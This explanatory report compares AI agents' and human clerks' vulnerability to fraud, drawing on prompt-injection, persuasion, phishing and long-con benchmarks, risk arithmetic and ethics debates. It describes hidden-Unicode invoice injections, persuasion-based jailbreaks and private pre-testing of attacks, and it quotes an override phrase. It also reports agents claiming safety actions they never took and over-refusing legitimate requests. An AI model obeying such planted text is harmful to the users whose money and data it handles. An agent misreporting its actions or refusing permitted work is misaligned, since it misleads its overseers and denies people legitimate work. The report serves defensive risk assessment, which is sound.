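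These tests differ in many ways besides the type of attack, so the figures don't prove that injection is the smaller danger. But they show that the association can't use an agent's result on dark patterns to estimate how often a planted instruction would hijack it. It can't make the reverse estimate either, because an agent that ignores every planted instruction may still accept every pre-ticked box.

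People and agents can both see a dark pattern, but planted instructions are often hidden from people. Even if the text were made visible, it might not test Daniel fairly. The sentence in the garden centre's newsletter was meant for AI assistants, so he would probably ignore it, and that would be very weak evidence of how he would respond to a lie meant for him.

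## Which tricks work on agents, on people, or on both

Daniel wouldn't see the garden centre's hidden sentence, but he might pay a well-written fake invoice. An agent might follow the hidden sentence and reject the invoice. Comparing their error rates is only useful for tricks that could fool both of them, and writers disagree about whether prompt injection is that kind of trick. OpenAI classes it as social engineering, whereas The Decoder treats it as a technical flaw.

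"Social engineering" describes an attack's method, deceiving or pressuring the target, while "prompt injection" describes its result, a model following planted instructions. A planted email with a convincing false claim about its sender can be both. A command in invisible characters may be only injection, since it can work without deceiving anyone. A fake invoice is only social engineering, because an agent that pays it is still doing its user's job, but on false information.

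For a comparison with people, it helps to sort attacks by what makes them work:

- **Persuasion** relies on pressure or a false story, and the same message could fool a person or an agent.
- **Machine-only attacks** rely on text that people can't see, or would see and not obey.
- **Long cons** build trust through harmless exchanges and then exploit it.

### Persuasion

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested whether tactics that work on people also work on language models. They used the seven principles of persuasion from the book *Influence* by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was one of the researchers. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote two prompts of similar length and tone, only one of which applied the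 principle. They ran every combination of model, substance and prompt 500 times, for 126,000 conversations in total. The models complied with 35.3% of the plain requests and 51.3% of the persuasive ones.

Commitment, which salespeople call a foot in the door, had the largest effect. The researchers first made a related request that was easier to grant, then made the real request once the model had answered. This raised compliance from 47% to 83%. Flattery had a much smaller effect, and a model's reasoning sometimes included a remark that the user was trying to flatter it.

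Meincke and colleagues call this behaviour "parahuman". They suspect that models learned it from human writing, in which people defer to experts and keep their commitments, and from training that rewards polite, cooperative answers. Some of the results may have a simpler cause, which is that models continue text. After a model has answered one chemistry question, the most natural continuation is to answer the next. The scarcity test also didn't look much like human persuasion, since the researchers wrote the request in a format meant for software and added a countdown to a restart.

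The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether models yield more easily than people do. It also tested jailbreaking rather than prompt injection, because the persuasive text came from the user. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same seven principles in planted text. Agents attempted 18 ordinary tasks, such as looking up a calendar event, on copies of Gmail, Amazon, LinkedIn and three other popular websites from an existing test environment. A passage planted on the site urged the agent to click a button or link that led to an attacker's page. The six models clicked in 25% of 3,780 runs overall, with rates ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

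The table compares the two experiments. Each TRAP rate is the published count of successful attacks divided by 540, the number of runs for each principle.

| Principle | Plain requests granted | Persuasive requests granted | TRAP injections that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment or consistency | 47% | 83% | 31% |
| Social proof (others do it) | 57% | 76% | 32% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 23% | 45% | 18% |
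| Authority | 25% | 35% | 24% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 24% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 21% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 25% |

Commitment and social proof worked well in both experiments, while unity worked well only in the first. The results depend heavily on the wording of each appeal, and Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a ranking.

TRAP can't show how well persuasion works alone, because every planted passage also used one of five techniques aimed at language models. One technique added a fixed string of text known to confuse models, and another supplied ready-made reasoning for the model to continue. Success rates varied about as much across the five techniques (15% to 31%) as across the seven persuasion principles (18% to 32%). The least effective technique was the plain command to ignore earlier instructions, which fits OpenAI's report that the most effective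 real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering.

In TRAP, Korgul and colleagues also ran two smaller tests on other features of the attack. When they changed up to a fifth of the wording to mention the user's task, the success rate in one calendar task rose from 3.3% to 18.6%. Fraudsters personalise emails for the same reason. In the other test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked 46% of the buttons but only 6% of the links on the same email task. Human persuasion doesn't obviously explain so large a gap, though nobody showed the same pages to people.

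### Phishing emails adapted to the agent

Persuasion can also fool agents without machine-specific techniques. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, tested email agents on messages that had to resemble ordinary correspondence, with no commands to override the agent's instructions and no fake system messages. The agent read one email at a time and chose an action. The study counted a phishing email as caught if the agent reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed. It counted the agent as complying if it clicked the link, provided information or drafted an unsafe reply.

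Tan and colleagues started with phishing emails from public collections, some about 20 years old. All six agents caught every email and complied with none. An employer who ran only this test would conclude that the agents were far safer than staff, who fail some phishing tests.

The researchers then adapted the emails to each agent. One model drafted instructions for writing phishing emails, and another wrote emails from them. The first model revised the instructions based on the agent's responses, and the software kept only the revisions that made the agent do worse. Qwen3.7-Plus's failure score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed emails, compliance and false alarms, rose from 0.12 on unadapted synthetic emails to 0.95 on adapted ones. Kimi-K2.5 also missed many emails and often complied. Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 missed many but complied less often.

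Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed comparatively stable, and Sonnet 5 caught every email, including those adapted to the other five agents. Tan and colleagues also wrote one general set of instructions, based on what had worked so far, and tested the resulting emails on nine more agents. Four of these caught fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%. The batches were small, apparently about a dozen phishing emails each, so the exact rates are rough, but the differences between agents are too large to dismiss.

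The most successful emails presented the request as the next step in work already under way. In one, a supposed colleague thanked the recipient for an update, referred to a recent meeting and asked for an access code needed to finish the job. Emails that relied on authority and urgency did badly. When the researchers rewrote the general instructions to use those two appeals instead, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught every email. Staff training often warns about urgent orders from the boss, and a great deal of that advice is presumably in the models' training data.

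Tan and colleagues didn't test people either. A busy clerk like Daniel might well miss a request that reads like routine project work, but he would usually know whether the project existed. The agents had only the email, with no earlier correspondence to check it against. A fair comparison would have to give people and agents the same mailbox. It would also have to adapt the emails to the people, since a fraudster who studies Daniel's job will write a better lie.

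### Text that only a machine reads or obeys

Attackers can hide a whole sentence in an email where the recipient can't see it. Microsoft (2026) describes one method, called ASCII smuggling. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each text character, includes a largely obsolete block that duplicates English letters, digits and punctuation. Most programs don't display these duplicates, but a model that receives the raw text can decode them. The flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales use the same characters, so emails containing them set off Microsoft's first detector by mistake.

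An email can contain invisible characters without being an attack on an AI agent. In February 2026, an improved detector began flagging more than a million emails a day, but the ones Microsoft sampled contained no instructions for AI. The senders were targeting people looking for business loans, and had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise the words.

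In other campaigns, attackers did write for both readers. Mascellino's report on the October emails that Barracuda analysed includes a case very close to Daniel's job, in which an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant summarising it to add a fake priority item about a change to a supplier's payment details. Daniel would never see the instructions, but he might act on the item in his assistant's summary.

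*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign from 22 October that also combined invoice fraud with hidden text. The visible text asked a company's financial controller to pay about $88,000 to a supposed cybersecurity supplier. The email appeared to come from the company's chief executive or co-founder, included a made-up chain of earlier replies, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. The sender hid instructions for an email agent by both writing them in invisible Unicode characters and placing them in a part of the email with no height or width.

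Sublime Security's *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* reports that almost all the injections this email security firm sees are attempts to make AI security tools pass a message as harmless. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an early example, a fake Booking.com invoice sent in September 2025. Its hidden text included comments in several languages, probably to confuse the scanner, and an instruction to classify the email as benign.

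People can see or hear other attacks that work only on machines. In the Schneier on Security essay, the drive-through worker hears the customer's demand for the cash and refuses. The strings of text that confuse models in TRAP are visible but mean nothing to a person. People are safe from these attacks because the text doesn't influence them, and researchers could confirm that by showing it to them. They can't run the same test on invisible text, because making it visible changes the attack.

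### Long cons

Con artists often spend weeks winning a victim's trust. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Long Con on the Web*, tried the same approach on three coding agents within a single task. They built websites that looked like official guides to jobs such as processing travel expenses, and let the agents find them through a search tool. Each site gave five pieces of correct advice, which the agent could confirm worked. The last page then presented a harmful action, such as sending a letter in the company's name to an outside address, as the next step. The agent could always finish its task safely without that action.

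The researchers tested 56 such scenarios and counted an attack as successful if it worked in either of two attempts. Against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded in 25.0% of scenarios when the site gave no help first and in 85.7% after five helpful steps. Against ZCode, an agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash, the rate rose from 37.5% to 67.9%. Help from the site also made two existing injection methods more effective.

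The long con needed persuasion as well as a record of helping. Its last page also used an invented rule, a threat of loss, a deadline, the offer of a short cut and official-looking branding. When Xu and colleagues kept the five helpful steps but removed the rule, success against Codex fell to 12.5%, lower than with the rule and no help. They describe the agents' behaviour as "trust-like" and don't claim that agents trust a website in the way people do. As with the foot in the door, an agent that has followed a guide five times may simply continue the pattern.

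The older GLM-5.1 fell for the trick in 25.0% of scenarios, against 67.9% for the newer GLM-5.3-Flash, apparently because the older model checked more and was less eager to finish. A simple rule worked better than either model's judgement. Xu and colleagues told the agents to take a sensitive action only if the user or the company's rules had asked for it, the task required it and the company's permission list allowed it. With that rule, the attack never succeeded against Codex or ZCode, and both agents completed every task. A housing association could give Daniel almost the same rule about suppliers' websites.

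*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a long con closer to those that target families. It is the benchmark in which added injections ended many scams before they reached the large sums. In its basic version, an attacker played by GPT-5.4 poses as someone the user trusts and messages an agent that controls the user's apps. The attacker chats, asks for a small sum such as a ¥50 fee, and works up to thousands. If the agent refuses, the attacker may switch from urgency to an emotional appeal. The attack succeeds if the agent transfers money or leaks credentials.

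On the 160 Chinese tasks, attack success rates ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against the small model Qwen3-8B. On the English tasks, which didn't include GPT-6, they ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.4 than against Gemini 3.1 in Chinese (18.1% versus 52.5%), but more often in English (43.1% versus 38.8%). So even for one kind of attack, a model has no single success rate that an employer could compare with a human one.

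Agents seldom checked claims as a careful person would, by calling the relative or looking up the record. Every model checked fewer than 32% of the claims it had a chance to check, and the average on the Chinese tasks was about 14.5%. GPT-6 checked only 13.8%, so its good result probably reflects general caution. GPT-5.4's caution led it to refuse 45% of the requests in a separate set of legitimate ones. Agents also reported precautions they had never taken, such as calling the police. On the Chinese tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 claims about actions it had not carried out.

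Checking the attacker's story would have helped in many of these cases. Attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker knew a lot about the user and the agent could not verify the story. In the hardest tasks, an accomplice answered the agent's call and confirmed the lie, which would fool many people too.

He et al. quote the US Federal Trade Commission's figure of $3.5 billion in reported losses to impostors in 2025. The losses show that such scams work on people, but nobody knows how many attempts the scammers made, so we can't calculate how often they succeed.

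### Whether scam resistance and injection resistance are separate abilities

He et al. infer from SEA that an agent's resistance to scams and its resistance to injected commands are "orthogonal", meaning unrelated. If so, the association could not judge one from a test of the other. Their main evidence is that adding injected commands to the scam more than doubled the attack success rate for GPT-6 but more than halved it for Opus 4.6. Each figure is based on 160 tasks, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either change.

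The results for all 11 models look less clear-cut. With injection added, the rate rose for eight models and fell for three. Still, models that did badly in one version tended to do badly in the other (the correlation is about 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Qwen3-8B, Seed-2.0 and DeepSeek-v4 had high rates in both.

That correlation doesn't refute He and colleagues either. Both versions contained the scam, so a model that was bad at spotting scams would tend to fail in both, even if its resistance to injection were entirely separate. To find out whether the two are separate, researchers would have to test the injected commands without the scam, and SEA has no such test.

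Stronger evidence that the two vulnerabilities are partly separate comes from two models that He and colleagues retested with added safety instructions. The instructions eliminated almost all of GPT-5.4's failures on ordinary scams (from 18.1% to 0.6%) but only about a third of its failures with injection (from 68.8% to 45.0%). GLM-5's failure rate fell by 25 percentage points on ordinary scams and by six with injection. The instructions reduced both kinds of failure, but a defence that prevents nearly all failures of one kind can still leave many of the other.

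The injected commands in SEA were also crude: they appeared openly in the scammer's messages and ordered the agent to drop its safety rules and transfer the money. A person who received such a message from a supposed cousin would be suspicious at once, and Opus 4.6 seems to have reacted the same way. A well-hidden instruction, or one that reads like routine work, would arouse less suspicion. An evaluator therefore can't infer resistance to injection from resistance to scams, but the two may still have a lot in common.

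### Where a human baseline can exist

Researchers could measure how often people fall for persuasion and long cons. They could send Daniel and an agent the same fake invoice, or have the same false relative approach both. None of the experiments on agents described here made this comparison, though nothing in the attacks prevents it. A long con would be harder to match, because a person may take weeks to win over while an agent may follow a bad guide within minutes.

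The human baseline for machine-only attacks is close to zero, which is clear without a test because nobody obeys a sentence written in characters that the screen doesn't show. An agent held to that baseline would fail after one successful attack. But if evaluators left such attacks out because they have no human counterpart, an agent could pass with no defense against them.

An average over all attacks depends on which attacks criminals choose. Suppose Daniel falls for 10% of persuasive emails and no hidden instructions, while an agent falls for 5% of persuasive emails and 40% of hidden instructions (all four figures are invented). If 900 of 1,000 malicious emails use persuasion and 100 use hidden instructions, Daniel falls for 90 and the agent for 85, so the agent passes the human benchmark. If criminals then switch to 500 of each because more firms use agents, Daniel falls for 50 and the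 agent for 225, although neither has become easier to fool.

The association therefore needs a separate standard for each kind of attack. Near zero is a reasonable target for invisible text, because software can remove most of it before the model reads the email, and both Microsoft and Barracuda recommend doing so. Visible commands are harder to remove without deleting things the agent needs to read.

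The zero also applies only when Daniel works without an assistant. If he reads summaries written by an agent, a hidden instruction can reach him as advice from a tool he relies on. Researchers could measure how often people act on such advice, but that rate would describe Daniel and the agent together, so it couldn't be used as the record of the clerk the agent might replace.

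## How repeated attempts, identical copies and access change the expected harm

A separate standard for each kind of attack would tell the housing association how often one attempt succeeds, but not how much money it stands to lose. For that it needs the expected loss, which is the average harm over a period:

Expected loss = number of attacks × chance that an attack succeeds × harm per success

Suppose thieves send Daniel 100 fraudulent emails a year, he falls for 4% of them, and each success costs £10,000 (the figures in pounds are invented). The expected loss is 100 × 0.04 × £10,000, or £40,000 a year. An agent that also falls for 4% could cost far more. If it answers within seconds at any hour, thieves may send it 500 emails a year, and if it can pay larger invoices than Daniel, each success may cost £25,000. The association's expected loss would then be £500,000 a year. But if the agent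 could only propose payments, and a manager caught most of the bad ones, the average success might cost £500, and the expected loss from the same 500 emails would be £10,000. Under a pass mark of 4%, Daniel and both versions of the agent would count as equally safe.

The parts of the formula also affect each other. Thieves prefer targets that pay well, so an employer who doubles an agent's payment limit may attract more attacks and more than double the expected loss. Two risks with the same expected loss can also have very different worst cases. Forty thefts of £1,000 a year and a 4% annual chance of a single £1 million theft both have an expected loss of £40,000 a year, but only the £1 million theft could bankrupt the association.

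### One attempt and two hundred

Attackers seldom give up after one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table applies this formula to three measured rates. The lowest and highest come from the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. The middle one comes from OpenAI's tests of its model GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 97.13% of indirect injections (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026).

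| Success rate of one attempt | At least one success in 10 | In 100 | In 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 39% | 63% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol) | 25% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Repeated attempts also raise the risk for people. If an employee gets 100 fraudulent emails a year and has a 4% chance of falling for each, the chance of paying at least one thief is 98%. But after two strange emails, the employee may grow wary and warn colleagues, which makes a third less likely to succeed. An AI agent often starts each task with no memory of the last attempt.

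Real attempts on agents aren't independent either, so the formula can be badly wrong. VentureBeat reports figures from Claude Opus 4.6's system card, the document in which its developer publishes tests of the model. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 99% by the 24th attempt, but the measured figure was 78.6% by the 200th.

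The likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that in 20 of 100 tasks each attempt works 80% of the time, and in the other 80 no attempt ever works. The average success rate of a first attempt is 16%, but repeated attempts can never break more than 20% of the tasks. If tasks differ in difficulty and nothing else changes, using the average rate in the formula overstates the risk from repetition.

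The contest results fit this explanation. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly and every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, at least one attack would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios, but this happened in only 13. Participants could choose which scenarios to focus on, which may account for part of the shortfall, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least one attack succeeded in all 37 scenarios.

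Learning, by contrast, makes the formula understate the risk, because an attacker who revises each message after seeing the last one fail has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. In the contest, successes mostly rose in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. For several models, successes rose faster for a while, somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found an effective approach and were reusing it.

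An attacker with a stock of good messages needs few attempts, as an earlier contest showed. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that the organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. A single attack per scenario made the agents break their rules in 20% to 60% of the 44 scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks, most models failed in nearly all of them. The formula predicts this well, since ten independent attempts at 20% would succeed at least once 89% of the time. The organisers had chosen attacks that had already worked on some model in the same scenario, so no impossible tasks lowered the figure.

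### Reading the rates in system cards

Developers have since reported lower rates. In August 2026, OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The average success rate was 3.77% in OpenAI's indirect tests, which are closer to the association's problem. The rate for GPT-6 Sol, published in October, was 2.87%, about a quarter lower if the tests are comparable.

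The value of that improvement depends on what the thief wants. A thief who claims false refunds gains a little from every success, so a quarter fewer successes means a quarter less money. But one who wants the tenants' files needs to succeed only once, and with 100 independent attempts, the chance of getting them falls only from 98% to 95%.

Where the agent works also matters. The attack that succeeded against Opus 4.6 when it used a screen failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. Extra safeguards on the screen-using version reduced the 200-attempt figure from 78.6% to 57.1%. In the contest, 16.2% of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro when it operated a computer, and 8.9% when it called tools directly. An association that relied only on the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of an agent that clicks through a bank's website.

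The perfect coding result, 200 failed attacks in a row, is good evidence that the success rate is below about 1.5%, but it is quite compatible with a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a thief who sent 10,000 messages would expect ten successes.

An attack success rate can also measure either the share of attempts that worked or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, gives a rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 in coding, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, in a test with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of attempts, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it is the share of scenarios, that chance would average only 0.41% across the scenarios tested.

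Overall verdicts on a model can therefore conflict without anybody being wrong, because a model can improve on one test and get worse on another. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran both contests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, found that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and objected that Anthropic had given this little prominence under a reassuring headline. The association needs the result for the job it has in mind.

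These rates don't measure a real thief's chance of success. TechRepublic makes this point about OpenAI's tests, and it applies to the contests too. Participants in the later contest could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A thief writing to the association would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one message to the agent, but add that even a low rate matters when agents process thousands of outside texts a day.

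### Ten thousand inboxes

A thief can send the same message to many targets as well as try one target repeatedly. Suppose 10,000 companies each employ a clerk, and each clerk independently has a 5% chance of falling for the thief's email. About 500 clerks will fall for it, and the number will nearly always be between 430 and 570.

Suppose 10,000 copies of one agent replace the clerks, and they share every weakness, so a message fools either all of them or none. If a message still has a 5% chance of working and the thief sends one untested message to every copy, there is a 5% chance of 10,000 victims and a 95% chance of none. The average is still 500, so sharing weaknesses doesn't by itself raise the expected number of victims. It replaces fairly predictable losses with a small chance of a very large one, which is worse for an insurer that could pay 500 claims but not 10,000.

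Private testing raises the average number of victims. Suppose the thief writes 50 messages and tries them on a private copy first. If each independently has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The thief then sends a message that worked to all 10,000 companies. The expected number of victims is about 9,200, roughly 18 times the 500 expected among the clerks, although a single untested message has the same 5% chance against a clerk or a copy. Testing on clerks would gain the thief nothing in this example, because one clerk's reaction doesn't predict another's.

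The example makes two extreme assumptions, that clerks respond independently and that copies of an agent all react alike. Clerks aren't independent, since a well-written email fools more of them than a clumsy one. Copies of an agent don't all react alike, because their output is partly random and they work in different inboxes. If the tested message fooled half the copies, the thief could expect about 4,600 victims. If it fooled one copy in ten, the thief could expect about 920. A thief who tried 50 emails on clerks might find one that fools 15% of them instead of 5%, and would then have 1,500 victims, more than with the agents in the one-in-ten case.

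The clones argument therefore depends on how often a tested message works in an inbox the thief has never seen. It probably works less often there than in the contest's reruns, which kept the inbox and task the same and had success rates of 50% or more against the Claude and GPT models.

### Transfer between models and the speed of a fix

Companies also use different models, which limits how many agents one message can fool. Dziemian and colleagues tried all their successful attacks on every model, regardless of which model each attack had first fooled. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. If 5,000 of the companies used each model, an average attack from the collection would fool about 2,650 of the Qwen agents and 125 of the Opus agents. Most of the protection comes from the stronger model rather than from variety itself. The collection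 also consists mainly of attacks that had fooled weaker models, and the few that had fooled Opus worked much better on other models.

Different models from the same developer can have similar weaknesses. In the 2025 contest, this was true of Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns of correlated failures, in which many systems fail together because they share a flaw.

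A new model version can still make many of an attacker's saved attacks useless. The attacks collected in the contest worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest.

Developers can also fix a flaw for every customer at once. Cross mentions EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, that let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything. Aim Security found the flaw and told Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers that May, so customers had nothing to install, and said no customers had been affected.

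Whether a fix within four months is fast enough depends on the attack. If a thief's message claimed the same number of victims every day for a year, a fix after four months would prevent two thirds of the harm, and a fix after 30 days would prevent 92%. If the thief sent all 10,000 messages in an hour, neither fix would help. EchoLeak did no reported damage during the four months it took to fix because researchers found it before criminals did.

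After a fix, the thief has to find another message that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/p attempts on average, or about 20 at a 5% chance and 200 at 0.5%. A more resistant model therefore makes each fix last longer, but a patient attacker will eventually get through. Skill also matters. In the later contest, the researchers identified five templates that worked across several scenarios with small changes, and four of the five each came from a single participant. But once such a template exists, attackers with much less skill can copy it.

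Identical copies reduce the expected harm when the developer finds a flaw first, or when an attack spreads slowly enough for the developer to notice and fix it, but they increase the harm when an attacker tests in private and then attacks all the copies at once.

### Recorded losses and planted pages

The Federal Trade Commission recorded $3.5 billion in impostor losses for 2025. The FBI separately counts business email compromise, in which a thief poses as a supplier or a boss to redirect a payment, as the thieves who write to Daniel do. In 2024 it received 21,442 such complaints, with losses of about $2.77 billion, or about $129,000 per complaint. Neither total covers unreported losses or failed attempts.

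The public record on prompt injection consists mostly of single cases and demonstrations, often involving small sums. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two real campaigns that the security firm Zscaler found. In one, attackers created a web page that posed as documentation for programming software. They used hidden text to tell coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and to explain how to pay the attacker in cryptocurrency. In the other, attackers imitated the site of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed agents to treat the copy as genuine. The attackers had pushed both pages up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them.

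Zscaler tried both pages on an agent running on each of 26 models. Four models made the $3 payment. Two others judged the fake DeBank site legitimate, but no model did so when it could compare the fake with the real one. These were Zscaler's own tests, so they show that the trick can work but don't establish whether it earned the attackers anything. A thief would need about 43,000 payments of $3 to match the average loss in the FBI's complaints. The attackers may have chosen a small sum deliberately, since an agent with a spending cap could still pay it and its user might never check.

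Cross cites IBM for a much larger figure, an average cost of $5.89 million per breach caused by prompt injection. Even if that figure is right, calculating the expected loss also requires the number of attacks and the share that succeed. Such an average can cover only breaches that a company noticed and traced to an injection, and those are probably the more serious ones.

To estimate how often agents encounter planted instructions, Khodayari searched about half of a public archive of the web from October 2025. Of 1.2 billion addresses, 9,676 had pages containing at least one planted instruction, or about one in 124,000. If Marta's agent read 200 web pages chosen at random before buying a kettle, it would encounter one on about one shopping trip in 620. The models in Khodayari's tests followed such instructions at most 8% of the time, so an agent like them would follow one on at most about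 one trip in 7,750.

Most of the instructions would also do Marta little harm. Website owners or operators had inserted four fifths of them, often in technical parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. The most common instruction was to return random numbers, and the next most common was to write a story.

Marta's real risk could still be much higher. Agents don't choose pages at random, and Zscaler's cases show attackers using search results to draw agents to their pages. Khodayari also had to search by keyword, using nearly 4,000 phrases like "ignore previous instructions". That search would miss an attack written like routine office work, such as OpenAI's example about restructuring materials. The archive also holds only public web pages, not the private inboxes where the association's agent would work.

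### Why a short record is hard to interpret

Few recorded losses could mean that agents are hard to fool, that few attackers have tried, or that victims don't notice. To account for unnoticed attacks, the expected-loss formula needs another factor, the share of successful attacks that somebody recognises and reports. The table gives three invented situations that would each produce £100,000 in recorded losses.

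| Explanation | Attacks | Success rate | Harm per success | Share recognised | Real loss | Recorded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 100,000 | 0.1% | £1,000 | 100% | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Low exposure | 2,000 | 5% | £1,000 | 100% | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Poor detection | 100,000 | 5% | £1,000 | 2% | £5,000,000 | £100,000 |

Some evidence supports each. Twenty-two of Zscaler's 26 models refused to pay, and developers report that their newer models resist more attacks. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside injection benchmark, and OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. But most attack success rates in the published tests are still well above 0.1%, at least for attackers as skilled and well informed as the testers.

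Low exposure is also plausible. Planted instructions are rare on the public web, and many agents can't yet move much money. Thieves who make an average of $129,000 from each successful fraudulent email to a person have little reason to learn how to attack agents for $3 payments.

The contest rewarded concealment, so it gives a rough measure of how easily an attack can escape notice. Of the attempts that achieved the harmful action, about 24% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% against Gemini 2.5 Pro also met the conditions for the agent's final answer. A user who read only that answer would therefore have missed roughly a quarter to a half of these hijackings. The headline rate of 0.5% for Opus 4.5 leaves out the attacks that a user could have spotted. With those included, Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times the headline rate.

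Even when a victim notices the loss, the cause may go unrecorded. If Daniel paid a thief because hidden text had put a false notice into his AI summary, as in the invoice email that Barracuda analysed, the association would report invoice fraud, and the police would have no reason to look for hidden text. The loss would then be counted among those caused by deceiving people, which would make people look easier to fool and agents safer than they are.

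If low exposure is the right explanation, the present record is a poor guide to the future. Thieves will have more reason to attack agents as companies let agents handle larger payments. In the table, an increase from 2,000 attacks to 100,000 would raise the loss from £100,000 to £5 million, even if the agents were no easier to fool.

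## Whether matching human reliability would be good enough

Suppose careful tests showed that the housing association would lose £40,000 a year to fraud with the agent, exactly what it loses now with Daniel. That figure already accounts for how many attacks arrive, how often they succeed and how much each one takes. The director would consider the matter settled, but a tenant whose records are in the same inbox might not. Their disagreement would be about fairness and responsibility rather than the figure.

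### The double-standard argument

The best-known philosophical argument for parity concerns explanations rather than fraud. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) respond to the complaint that nobody can see why a neural network turned down a loan by pointing out that nobody can see how a loan officer decides either. The officer can give reasons, but the decision may depend heavily on the first few seconds of the meeting, and people often invent reasons afterwards without realising it. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more transparency from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

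Zerilli and colleagues worry about this double standard's effect on policy. In 2018 a House of Lords committee wrote that regulators in fields such as medicine and finance must be able to insist on more transparent systems, "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy". Human experts in those fields can't explain their own decisions that fully, so the rule could keep worse human decisions in place where better tools would help most.

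The argument applies at least as well to fraud, because the association can compare losses in pounds, while a loan officer's transparency is hard to measure. If the board rejected every AI agent that a planted instruction could ever hijack, it would keep Daniel even when it could use an agent that lost half as much to fraud.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that a higher standard for algorithms should be the default. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An automatic system relied heavily on one sensor, and when the sensor failed, the system pushed the plane's nose down. A safer design would have made a difference. They argue that because people can redesign an algorithm but can't easily rewire a brain, people are more responsible for what the algorithm does. They accept that other considerations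 can override the default, for instance when the higher standard would keep out a tool that could lead to a breakthrough.

Zerilli and colleagues' warning applies to the association, because it can't retrain the model and has to choose between Daniel and the agent as they are today. Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument applies to the developer, who can retrain it. An agent that matches Daniel's reliability may therefore be a reasonable purchase for the association while the developer still has a duty to improve it.

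In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill (2024) denies that asking more of AI is a double standard. He argues that the hidden processes behind human decisions are stable, much the same from person to person, and reasonably safe, whereas those of AI systems change quickly and differ between systems. He would apply the same test to people, writing that if some humans changed as fast as AI and might be as indifferent to human concerns, nobody should entrust decisions to them either.

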